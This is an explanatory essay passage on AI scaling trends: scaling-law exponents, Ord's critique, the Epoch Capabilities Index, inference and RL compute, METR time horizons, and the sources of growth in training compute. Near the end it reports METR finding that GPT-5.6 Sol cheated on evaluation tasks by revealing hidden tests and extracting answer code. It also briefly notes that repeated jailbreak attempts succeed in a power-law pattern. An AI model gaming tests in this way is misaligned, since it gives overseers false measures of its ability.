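| Time to halve it, with compute growing fivefold a year | 8.6 years | 2.6 years |
| Effect of 70 times the compute | 19% lower | 51% lower |

Both columns can describe the same models. The apparent exponent for the total error equals the exponent for the part above the floor multiplied by that part's share of the total. If 30% of the error lies above the floor, an exponent of one-sixth for that part gives an apparent exponent of 0.05. The apparent exponent shrinks further as training removes more of the error above the floor.

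The figure of one-sixth is uncertain. Two analyses of the Chinchilla results gave exponents for data of 0.28 and 0.37, on either side of one-third. If model size had the same exponent as data, halving the error above the floor would take about 140 times the compute with the first exponent and about 42 times with the second.

Researchers also disagree about where the exponent comes from, which affects whether it can be improved. A common explanation is that a few words and facts appear constantly in language and most appear rarely, so a model that learns the common ones first needs ever more text for each further gain. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this by training small networks on random walks, which are sequences of steps between about 8,000 randomly connected points. These data contain no such pattern, yet the error still fell as a power law. Liu and Gore attribute the exponents to general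 features of today's networks, such as the formula that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. They argue that changing the data or the details of the network alters only the coefficients, like A in the basic law. If so, a fundamentally different design might scale better. But they present the fixed exponents as a hypothesis, and the exponents in the experiments by Barkeshli's group varied with the data, although those networks were very small.

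Another recent correction, to how laboratories choose a model's size, changes the picture less. Many laboratories train models of several sizes with the same compute, fit a parabola to the errors and choose the size at its lowest point. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this method gives a biased answer even with perfect data, because the true curve isn't a parabola. For Meta's Llama 3, they estimated that the bias wasted 6.5% of a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a loss of about $1.4 million. Compute is growing fivefold a year, so about two weeks of growth would make up for the loss.

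A better training procedure can also reduce the compute needed. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, found that a standard procedure needed up to 1.4 times as much compute as their new one to reach the same error. A 1.4-fold saving equals about two and a half months of growth in compute. The advantage increased with model size. If that trend continued, it would eventually amount to a better scaling exponent, but their largest model had only 2.6 billion parameters.

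### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that people have misread these laws, which inspired the enormous build-up of AI computing but are evidence of poor returns. He defined accuracy as one divided by the error, so halving the error doubles the accuracy. With Kaplan's exponent, the compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely meet powers above 3, and Ord wrote that they would rarely call a problem tractable if it scaled this badly. This steep growth is easy to miss on the published charts, because both axes are logarithmic and the designers stretched them until the line ran from corner to corner.

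Ord also pointed out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, an increase in resources from which one would hope to see improvement in any field. He granted that better algorithms were reducing the compute required about threefold a year, but argued that they lowered the constant in the formula and did not change the exponent. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that halving the error again would take another million times as much compute, and that halving it once more would probably be "game over".

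Ord's arithmetic is right for the total error, but the total includes a floor that no method could remove. For the error above that floor, the compute required grows with about the 6th power of the improvement, instead of the 20th. That is still steep, but it is polynomial, so exponential growth in compute reduces the removable error exponentially. If compute grows fivefold a year, that error shrinks by almost a quarter annually. Ord concluded that the Chinchilla curve scales even worse than a power law because it bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, but a power law with a floor bends in the same way.

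He accepted that AI had improved quickly but objected to how little it had improved per unit of resources. He thought people like Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who led the early scaling work, were enthusiastic because they saw room to spend far more on a technology of potentially vast value. He also conceded that real-world effects might scale much better than the technical measures. Sutton could accept all of this because he was comparing methods with one another, and a method that needs eight times the compute for a 10% gain still beats one that gains nothing from extra compute.

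### Why a small fall in error can matter

Suppose a 500-token page contains the solution to a math problem, and a single token gives the answer. If a model raises its probability for the correct answer from 1% to 99%, it goes from nearly always wrong to nearly always right. Its error on that token falls by 4.6, but its average error over the page falls by only 0.009. Most of the page is ordinary wording that the model could already predict fairly well. An ability that users care about can therefore appear while average error barely changes.

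Conversely, a model can lower its average error by learning the stock phrases of legal notices, an improvement few users would notice. The scaling law predicts the average error but not which tokens the model will get better at predicting.

The GPT models are the obvious example supporting the reply to Ord. With an exponent of 0.05, 70 times the compute lowers the total error by only 19%, yet Ord himself described the leap from each of these models to the next as very perceptible. Such impressions are hard to compare across many years and models, though, so a proper test of the reply requires a measure of ability.

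### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks, or standard tests, don't remain useful for long, because early models score almost nothing and later ones nearly 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining many of them into one scale, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, resembles one that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

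1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

In this formula, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from a table of scores. Some models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, which lets Epoch AI compare the benchmarks' difficulty and therefore compare models that had no benchmark in common.

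Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a larger α. The calculation doesn't use compute or release dates. The scale for capability and difficulty is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150.

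In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found, in data from September 2026, that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since then. The leading models without this feature improved by 6 points a year from 2023 to early 2025. The record rose from 137 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

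Fivefold growth a year is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so 14 points a year is 20 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Like the 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in chess, this ratio doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of methods, which improved over the same years. Compute grew fivefold a year throughout, so the earlier rate of 6 points a year would imply fewer than 9 points per tenfold increase. Training compute alone can't easily explain why the gain per tenfold increase more than doubled.

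Two pairs of models in Epoch AI's table show that scores also rose for reasons other than more compute. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1, and DeepSeek-R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7. The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by adding reinforcement learning to the network underlying V3, at a small fraction of the original training cost, and gained about as much as the best models gain in half a year. Meta's LLaMA-65B of February 2023 scores 109.7. Its Llama 3-8B of April 2024, a much smaller network trained on ten times as much text, scores 116.3, although it took only about a third more compute to train.

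Comparing models built with the same recipe gives a better estimate of how much compute contributes. Ho and colleagues did this for three families of Llama models and found that capability rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Their central estimate is that just over half of the yearly rise in frontier capability would have happened even if training compute had stayed constant, but the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

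Epoch AI's current table gives a similarly wide range. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the larger one took ten times the compute, and it scores 15 points higher. In the Llama 3.1 family, the largest model took about fifty times the compute of the smallest and scores 14 points higher, or 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, these slopes would raise the frontier by about 11 and 6 points a year, or about 75% and 40% of the observed yearly gain of 14 points. All these models are well below today's frontier, where the slope may be different.

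These figures partly support the reply to Ord. At 8 to 15 points per tenfold increase, 70 times the compute alone would add roughly 15 to 28 points. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 20 points, so a 19% fall in total error would correspond to a large gain in ability. But another gain of the same size would require a further 70-fold increase in compute, so returns on this scale diminish as Ord described.

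### What a straight line on the index means

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the score. The spacing of the points comes largely from the assumed formula. Adding a fixed number of points multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, just as adding Elo points multiplies a chess player's odds of winning. A 14-point rise multiplies the odds by about 19 on ARC-AGI and about 3 on WeirdML. A different formula that stretched the top of the scale, with its curve adjusted to match, could fit the same scores and make the straight line bend upward.

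Progress looks exponential when measured by time horizon, a metric used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. When Epoch AI launched the index, a rise of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. If that relationship still holds, a rise of 14 points a year means that the time horizon grows about sevenfold annually, slightly faster than training compute. The same models can therefore show steady gains on the index and exponential gains in time horizon, both from exponentially growing inputs.

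Neither description settles whether progress is fast. The time horizon may matter to a company whose customers pay by the hour of work replaced, though a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily worth twice as much. Improvement may be much slower for a company that needs 99% reliability on short tasks. The benchmarks also favour certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up with reasoning models on three of four measures, including the index. Those three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers and laboratories have concentrated their reinforcement learning. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier data.

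A trend reaches a fixed level of ability on the same date whichever scale is used. If a job required a score of 190, and the best models scored 162 in mid-2026 and gained 14 points a year, they would reach 190 in mid-2028. Converting the scores to time horizons would give the same date. Nobody has established what scores most jobs require, or whether a benchmark score can represent a job's requirements.

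## Spending more computation on each answer

A laboratory trains a model once, but it can also use more computation each time the model answers a question. Researchers call this inference compute. For example, the model can make many independent attempts at the same problem or reason at greater length in a single attempt. Both methods require the extra computation again for every answer.

### Many attempts and a way to check them

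If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an even chance of solving it within 69 attempts. But the user has up to 69 answers, nearly all of them wrong, and needs a verifier to find the right one. A proof checker or a set of software tests can do this automatically. For a question such as how to run a business, somebody has to read and judge all the answers.

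Long tasks need many more attempts. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model gets each step right 90% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and the model needs about 134 attempts for an even chance of success. For a task of 100 steps, it would need about 26,000. Each doubling of the number of attempts lengthens the task the model can manage by only six or seven steps. This is the same kind of combinatorial explosion as in game search, but with a much smaller base.

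Making each step more reliable helps far more. At 95% per step, nine attempts give a better than even chance on the 50-step task.

Checking each step as it is done removes the exponential growth. The model repeats only the steps that fail, so each step takes 1/0.9 tries on average, and the whole task takes about 56 step-attempts. The 134 complete attempts would take 6,700. A 100-step task needs only about 111 step-attempts on average, because the work now grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it does when a designer can search groups of parts separately.

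Checking each step helps even if the checker is imperfect. If it misses one wrong step in ten and never rejects a right one, the 50-step task succeeds 58% of the time instead of 0.5%. A checker that evaluates only finished answers has to be much more accurate, because right answers are rare. If it accepts just 1% of the wrong ones, the first answer it accepts is right only about a third of the time.

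### Measured returns to repeated attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt. One test used SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, fixed 15.9% of the faults in one attempt and 56% within 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

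This was a large gain, but far smaller than the formula would give if all the faults were equally hard. With a 15.9% chance of fixing each fault, five attempts would have fixed 58% of them, and 250 would have fixed practically all. Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems with one attempt at each, and 7.1% with 10,000. If the problems had been equally hard, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86%. The gains are smaller because the model soon solves the easy problems, and further attempts go to problems it has almost no chance of solving. The Pythia models, which had seen little code in training, solved none of the contest problems even with 10,000 attempts.

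Brown and colleagues found that coverage often followed the curve

c ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are fitted numbers, both negative if coverage rises. Near full coverage, the unsolved share then falls as a power of the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) asks why, since on any single problem the chance of repeated failure falls exponentially. The spread of difficulty can explain it. If the chances of success were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average unsolved share after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), and halving it would take about twice as many attempts. With more problems close to impossible, the power is smaller. At a power of 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes ten times as many attempts. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, derived a similar power law from a statistical model of memorisation and confirmed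 it on a small generative model. The pattern also appears in attacks on AI systems, where repeated attempts to make a model break its safety rules succeed at a rate that follows the same kind of law.

Coverage counts a problem as solved even if nobody could have picked out the right answer. On MATH, a collection of competition-style word problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to choose an answer without knowing the solution, by taking the most common one or by having another neural network score them. The largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%, less than one percentage point for a hundred times the computation. Some of the coverage was probably luck, since many of the answers are small whole numbers and even a model with only 160 million parameters reached 57%.

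Where a verifier exists, several attempts with a weaker model can cost less than one attempt with a better model. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults in SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. One attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% and cost $51.

### Longer reasoning in one attempt

Independent attempts can't build on one another. A reasoning model writes out its intermediate work before answering, so it can use earlier results and go back when it detects a mistake. Laboratories train such models by reinforcement learning (RL), using a program to check answers and rewarding the correct ones. The model learns to check some of its own steps, though not reliably.

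The computation needed for a long chain of reasoning grows faster than its length, because the model uses all the earlier text to produce each new token. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model needs twice as much computation per token once the text reaches about 30,000 tokens as it does at the start, according to the approximation Brown and colleagues used. For very long chains, the total computation therefore grows roughly as the square of the length, which is fast but still polynomial.

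Spending more computation on each answer brings diminishing returns. Ord observes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that many models go from about 20% to 80% on a benchmark when they use 100 times as much inference compute, though some stop improving below 80%. The rise from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of success by 16, or by four for each tenfold increase in compute. Chess programs' odds of winning also rose about fourfold with each tenfold increase in computing power. The match is probably a coincidence, but in both cases steady gains took exponentially more computation.

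Written reasoning makes a large difference to what frontier models can do. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, published in September 2026, tested OpenAI's flagship model without letting it write out a chain of thought. The model succeeded half the time on tasks that probably take people 15 to 40 minutes. When allowed to reason and use tools, it reportedly manages tasks that take people about a working week, though on a different set of tests.

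Developers also combine the two methods. Epoch AI describes products that run several copies of a model on one question. One of them, Anthropic's research tool, uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as a simple chat. Dividing the work means that no single copy has to process an extremely long text.

### How much reinforcement learning is worth

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord credited most of the improvement in the first reasoning models to their longer chains of thought and only a little to better use of each token. He then asked what gains more reinforcement learning would bring.

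Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts from OpenAI's launch of its first reasoning model, o1, showing scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. With 100 times the inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times the RL training, it rose from about 33% to 66%. That slope is about half as steep on a logarithmic axis, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times the training. A later OpenAI chart is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% with 10,000 times the RL training. Ord also compared o1 with OpenAI's later model o3, which had about ten times the RL training and needed about a third as many tokens for the same score.

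Early reinforcement learning (RL) was still worthwhile because it used so little compute. Ord supposes that the increase from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pre-training, the initial training on text. Every user could then get the same results with a third of the reasoning. By July 2025, however, a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had used as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Using ten times as much RL from that point multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

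A rough calculation shows when that saves money. Suppose a laboratory has spent R on RL and would spend S on serving the model over its lifetime. Ten times as much RL would cost another 9R and save two-thirds of S, so it saves money overall only if S is more than 13.5 times R. Almost any popular model met that condition when R was a hundredth of the pre-training cost, but few may meet it once R equals the pre-training cost.

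Ord also estimated how much more RL would be needed to match the improvement from one numbered GPT model to the next. Drawing on two older studies, he equated a hundredfold increase in pre-training with a thousandfold increase in inference, and therefore with a millionfold increase in RL. Starting from Grok 4, that would take five new data centres for each of its 200,000 processors, and five years of the world's electricity. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps from RL before it became too expensive.

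Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that gains from RL come largely through longer reasoning but doubts Ord's factor of 10,000. It objects that the slopes behind that figure were read from a handful of points on charts with no numbers on their axes. Ord had found a version with relative numbers, which confirmed the hundredfold range, but the points are still few and come from one company. Epoch AI's better objection is that the slope depends on the training method. It cites an experiment in which a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used one, though at much smaller scale than o1. If OpenAI's slope doubled, Ord's 10,000 would become 100, and scaling up training would help as much as scaling up inference by the same factor. The estimate is too sensitive to the slope to support firm predictions about the next millionfold increase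 in computing power.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) studied the question with controlled experiments. It fits the pass rate R after an amount of training compute C to an S-curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is its ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. If B is 1, the model makes 91% of the possible gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. The researchers compared training choices in runs of 3,500 to 8,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), combined the best into a single recipe, and used the curve to predict the results of a run of up to 100,000 GPU-hours, which followed the prediction.

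A ceiling is a more serious limit than a shallow slope, because more compute cannot raise it. But the ceiling, A, is specific to a model, recipe and set of problems, and a better recipe can have a higher one. The study supports Epoch AI's point that methods matter, and it also gives reason to expect that each method will eventually stop improving with more compute.

### What happened to the price of one ability

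Epoch AI also replies that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, by its very rough estimate, because smaller models catch up with larger ones, models reason more concisely and chips get cheaper. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

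ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested a preview of o3 in December 2024. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, so using 172 times the compute roughly halved the failures. ARC Prize first put the cheaper setting at about $20 per puzzle, which implies about $3,400 for the more expensive one, but later suggested that the true cost might be ten times higher. 80,000 Hours puts the more expensive setting at over $1,000 per question.

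By 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. On the original estimate, a better score had become about 6,600 times cheaper in under two years. Compared with o3's cheap setting, the cost fell 38-fold and the failure rate dropped from 24% to 2%.

Brute force reached the high score first, and better models then made it cheap. Costs will probably fall more slowly for other abilities, because laboratories had a strong incentive to improve on such a famous benchmark and o3 started from an extravagant 1,024 attempts per puzzle. Epoch AI's rate, which would cut costs 25- to 100-fold in two years, is a more sensible guide to those abilities.

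Nobody yet knows how far the cost will fall for problems at the edge of what models can do. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported runs on 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. AI solved two under a fixed budget. Across all attempts it reportedly solved five, at a total cost of over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution. The runs were not a controlled comparison, so the difference between two and five doesn't show how much the extra spending helped.

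### Long tasks and the rate of failure

Users also want to give AI longer jobs, so the problem grows as models improve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how success falls with length. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a programming environment, has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

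2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model predicts that the longest task an agent can complete with 80% success is 0.32 times as long as T₅₀, its 50% time horizon. The ratio is about a seventh for 90% success and about a seventieth for 99%. Ord tested the 80% prediction on data from METR. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

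Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k:

2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

If k is 1, the rate of failure is constant, and if k is below 1, it appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model he analysed, mostly about 0.6, and this consistency persuaded Ord. For people, k was about 0.37. The table compares both versions with METR's estimates. It uses figures for o3 and GPT-5 that *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed on the forum LessWrong.

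| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if k = 1 | 80% horizon if k = 0.6 | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 14 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 21 minutes | 25 minutes |

METR's figures fall between the two in every case. The versions diverge widely at higher reliability, where GPT-5's 99% horizon would be two minutes with k = 1 and seven seconds with k = 0.6. Ord concluded that horizons at 99% reliability, which much useful work requires, are very uncertain.

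An agent's failure rate can also seem to fall over the course of a task when it is actually constant for each kind of task. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 90% chance. The agent would succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate would give 25% on two-hour tasks.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't distinguish these explanations and shows how repeated runs of the same task might. Running a task twice exposes the agent to twice the total risk of failure. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice in a row on a one-hour task as once on a two-hour task. If the rate falls as a task proceeds, two successes on the one-hour task are as likely as one success on a task longer than two hours. If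 the rate rises, the matching task is shorter than two hours. Zhao found no clear evidence in METR's data that the rate falls for any model. For the five most capable models in the older set of tasks, the evidence pointed to a rising rate. In the newer set, the result depended on whether people had been timed on the tasks or METR had estimated the times.

Zhao's results rest on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, including that a long task is like a shorter one that continues for longer. A long task may instead be harder at every point. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* models this alternative by treating a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, like a chess opponent's rating. Its model fits the data about as well as Ord's original model, without assuming a chain of steps.

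Retrying also has limits. Zhao cites an analysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, when about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. A 50% success rate therefore comes largely from a mix of tasks the agent nearly always completes and tasks it nearly always fails. If the agent has failed a task of the second kind, another attempt will probably fail too.

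### METR's time horizons and their ceiling

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks how the 50% and 80% horizons change as companies release new models. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, the 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months. Growth has since been faster. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's current fit has the horizon doubling every 129 days since 2023, with a margin of error from 104 to 158. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR's November 2026 update put the doubling time at 3.6 months and the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold a year, while training compute grows fivefold.

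If Ord's constant rate is even roughly right, this growth means that failure rates are halving every few months. An agent with a one-hour horizon fails in half of all human-hours of work, and one with a 40-hour horizon fails in 1.7% of them. A 50% chance of completing a 50-step task requires 98.6% reliability per step, and a 100-step task requires 99.3%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can complete, so a steady proportional fall in errors produces exponential growth in horizons. Doubling the number of attempts, by contrast, added only six or seven steps in the earlier example.

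If the failure rate is constant, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. The delay is three and a half years if horizons double every seven months, and about two years if they double every four. It is longer if k is below 1.

The measurements are weakest for the longest tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. With those tasks, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it called higher estimates unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still described these abilities as increasingly difficult to measure.

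An automatic test is a verifier, and a model trained to pass tests can learn to exploit their flaws. With more attempts or more training, it finds more flaws. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted the source code that contained the answer. According to Metavert, METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% illegitimate.

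METR's tasks are also weighted towards work that a program can check. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's figures on its own research work show the same weakness. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend predicts. Real work is messier than a benchmark, so this is good evidence against applying the trend directly to jobs, though it covers only four months at one company.

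### What a longer horizon costs

METR tries to find the best performance a model can achieve, so it lets models keep working until their results stop improving. The time horizon can therefore rise whether the price of having a model do an hour's worth of human work rises, falls or stays the same.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 to divide the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human-hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. The total cost therefore rose from about $10 to $240, or 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour at either length. At the limit of its ability, where it would fail half the time, o3 cost $350 per human-hour.

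Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that part of METR's trend comes from spending that can't continue. The sample was small, the prices for OpenAI's models may have been too high, and he didn't plot cost against release date, so the chart doesn't establish that hourly costs rise over time.

More recently, however, work that models can already do appears to be getting cheaper. In November 2026 OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra, released that September, by 5.2 percentage points on a test of professional tasks at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This comparison is OpenAI's own and covers only one benchmark.

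Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because new abilities can be expensive when they first appear even while the price of existing ones falls. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a task that initially costs ten times what a customer will pay becomes affordable 12 to 17 months later.

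## What has made computing power grow

The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to the trends page that Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of four- to sixfold for the yearly rate. Training chips have improved much more slowly, and most of the growth has come from laboratories spending more.

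### Price, money and time

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year and that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2

which is close to the observed fivefold growth.

Runs have also become longer. Epoch AI examined 38 leading models and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. This growth is already part of the rise in cost, because using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 leaves 2.5, the yearly growth in spending on the chips that work at any one time. The full breakdown is then

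2.5 × 1.4 × 1.49 = 5.2

On a logarithmic scale, where factors add up, spending on larger clusters of chips accounted for just over half of the growth, better performance per dollar for about a quarter and longer runs for about a fifth. Multiplying all three published rates (3.5, 1.4 and 1.49) would give 7.3, but that counts the longer runs twice.

The close match is weaker confirmation than it looks. Researchers usually estimate the cost of a run from the number of chips and the hours they ran, so cost and compute aren't independent measurements. The rates also cover different periods. An older estimate of price-performance growth, 1.35-fold a year, would make the product 4.7, which is also within Epoch AI's range.

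Another breakdown counts chips instead of dollars. In *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, Heffernan reports Epoch AI's figures for models trained since 2018: each year, training used 1.7 times as many chips, which ran 1.5 times as long and worked 1.4 times as fast. Heffernan presents these as the factors behind growth of four- to fivefold a year, but they multiply to only 3.6. The smaller total explains why Epoch AI credits longer runs with about a third of the growth since 2018, because a 1.5-fold increase accounts for a larger share of 3.6-fold growth than of four- to fivefold growth.

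### What chips alone would have done

A 10,000-fold increase in compute took less than six years. It would have taken about 23 if a laboratory's budget had stayed constant and price-performance had risen 49% a year. At that rate, better price-performance contributed roughly a tenfold increase over the actual period, and higher spending contributed a more than thousandfold increase.

Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, means 1.41-fold growth a year. The price-performance of AI chips has improved only slightly faster than that, while training compute has grown far faster than either. This weakens Sutton's premise that general methods win because computation keeps getting cheaper, since falling costs account for the smaller part of the growth in training compute during the period when language models became his best-known example.

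Epoch AI calculates price-performance by dividing the combined speed of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. It measures speed in bit-operations, so an operation on a 16-bit number counts twice as much as one on an 8-bit number. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance grew 49% a year, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

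Twelve quarters with one such jump are a short period from which to infer a trend, but a comparison over nine years gives the same growth rate. Nvidia's GB300, a late Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold, or 49% a year.

The figures for performance per dollar reflect sellers' profits as well as engineering. Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI's price for the TPU is what Google pays to obtain it, while its price for the GB300 includes Nvidia's large margin. An outside customer would probably pay more than Google does for the TPU. All the speeds are theoretical peaks, which real programs don't reach.

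### Moravec's and Kurzweil's curves

Moravec and Kurzweil expected performance per dollar to improve faster than this. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) plotted the computing power per dollar of 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. The doubling time had shrunk to a year by the end of the series, so he called the growth faster than exponential. Kurzweil expected new technologies to keep such growth going. The performance per dollar of AI chips now doubles every 1.7 years, which is slightly slower than Moravec's figure for computers in the 1980s.

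The comparison is inexact because Moravec rated general-purpose computers by the instructions they carried out, while the recent figures cover chips that are fast mainly at the arithmetic neural networks use. Moving AI work from general-purpose processors to such chips also brought a large gain, which a series that starts in 2023 does not include.

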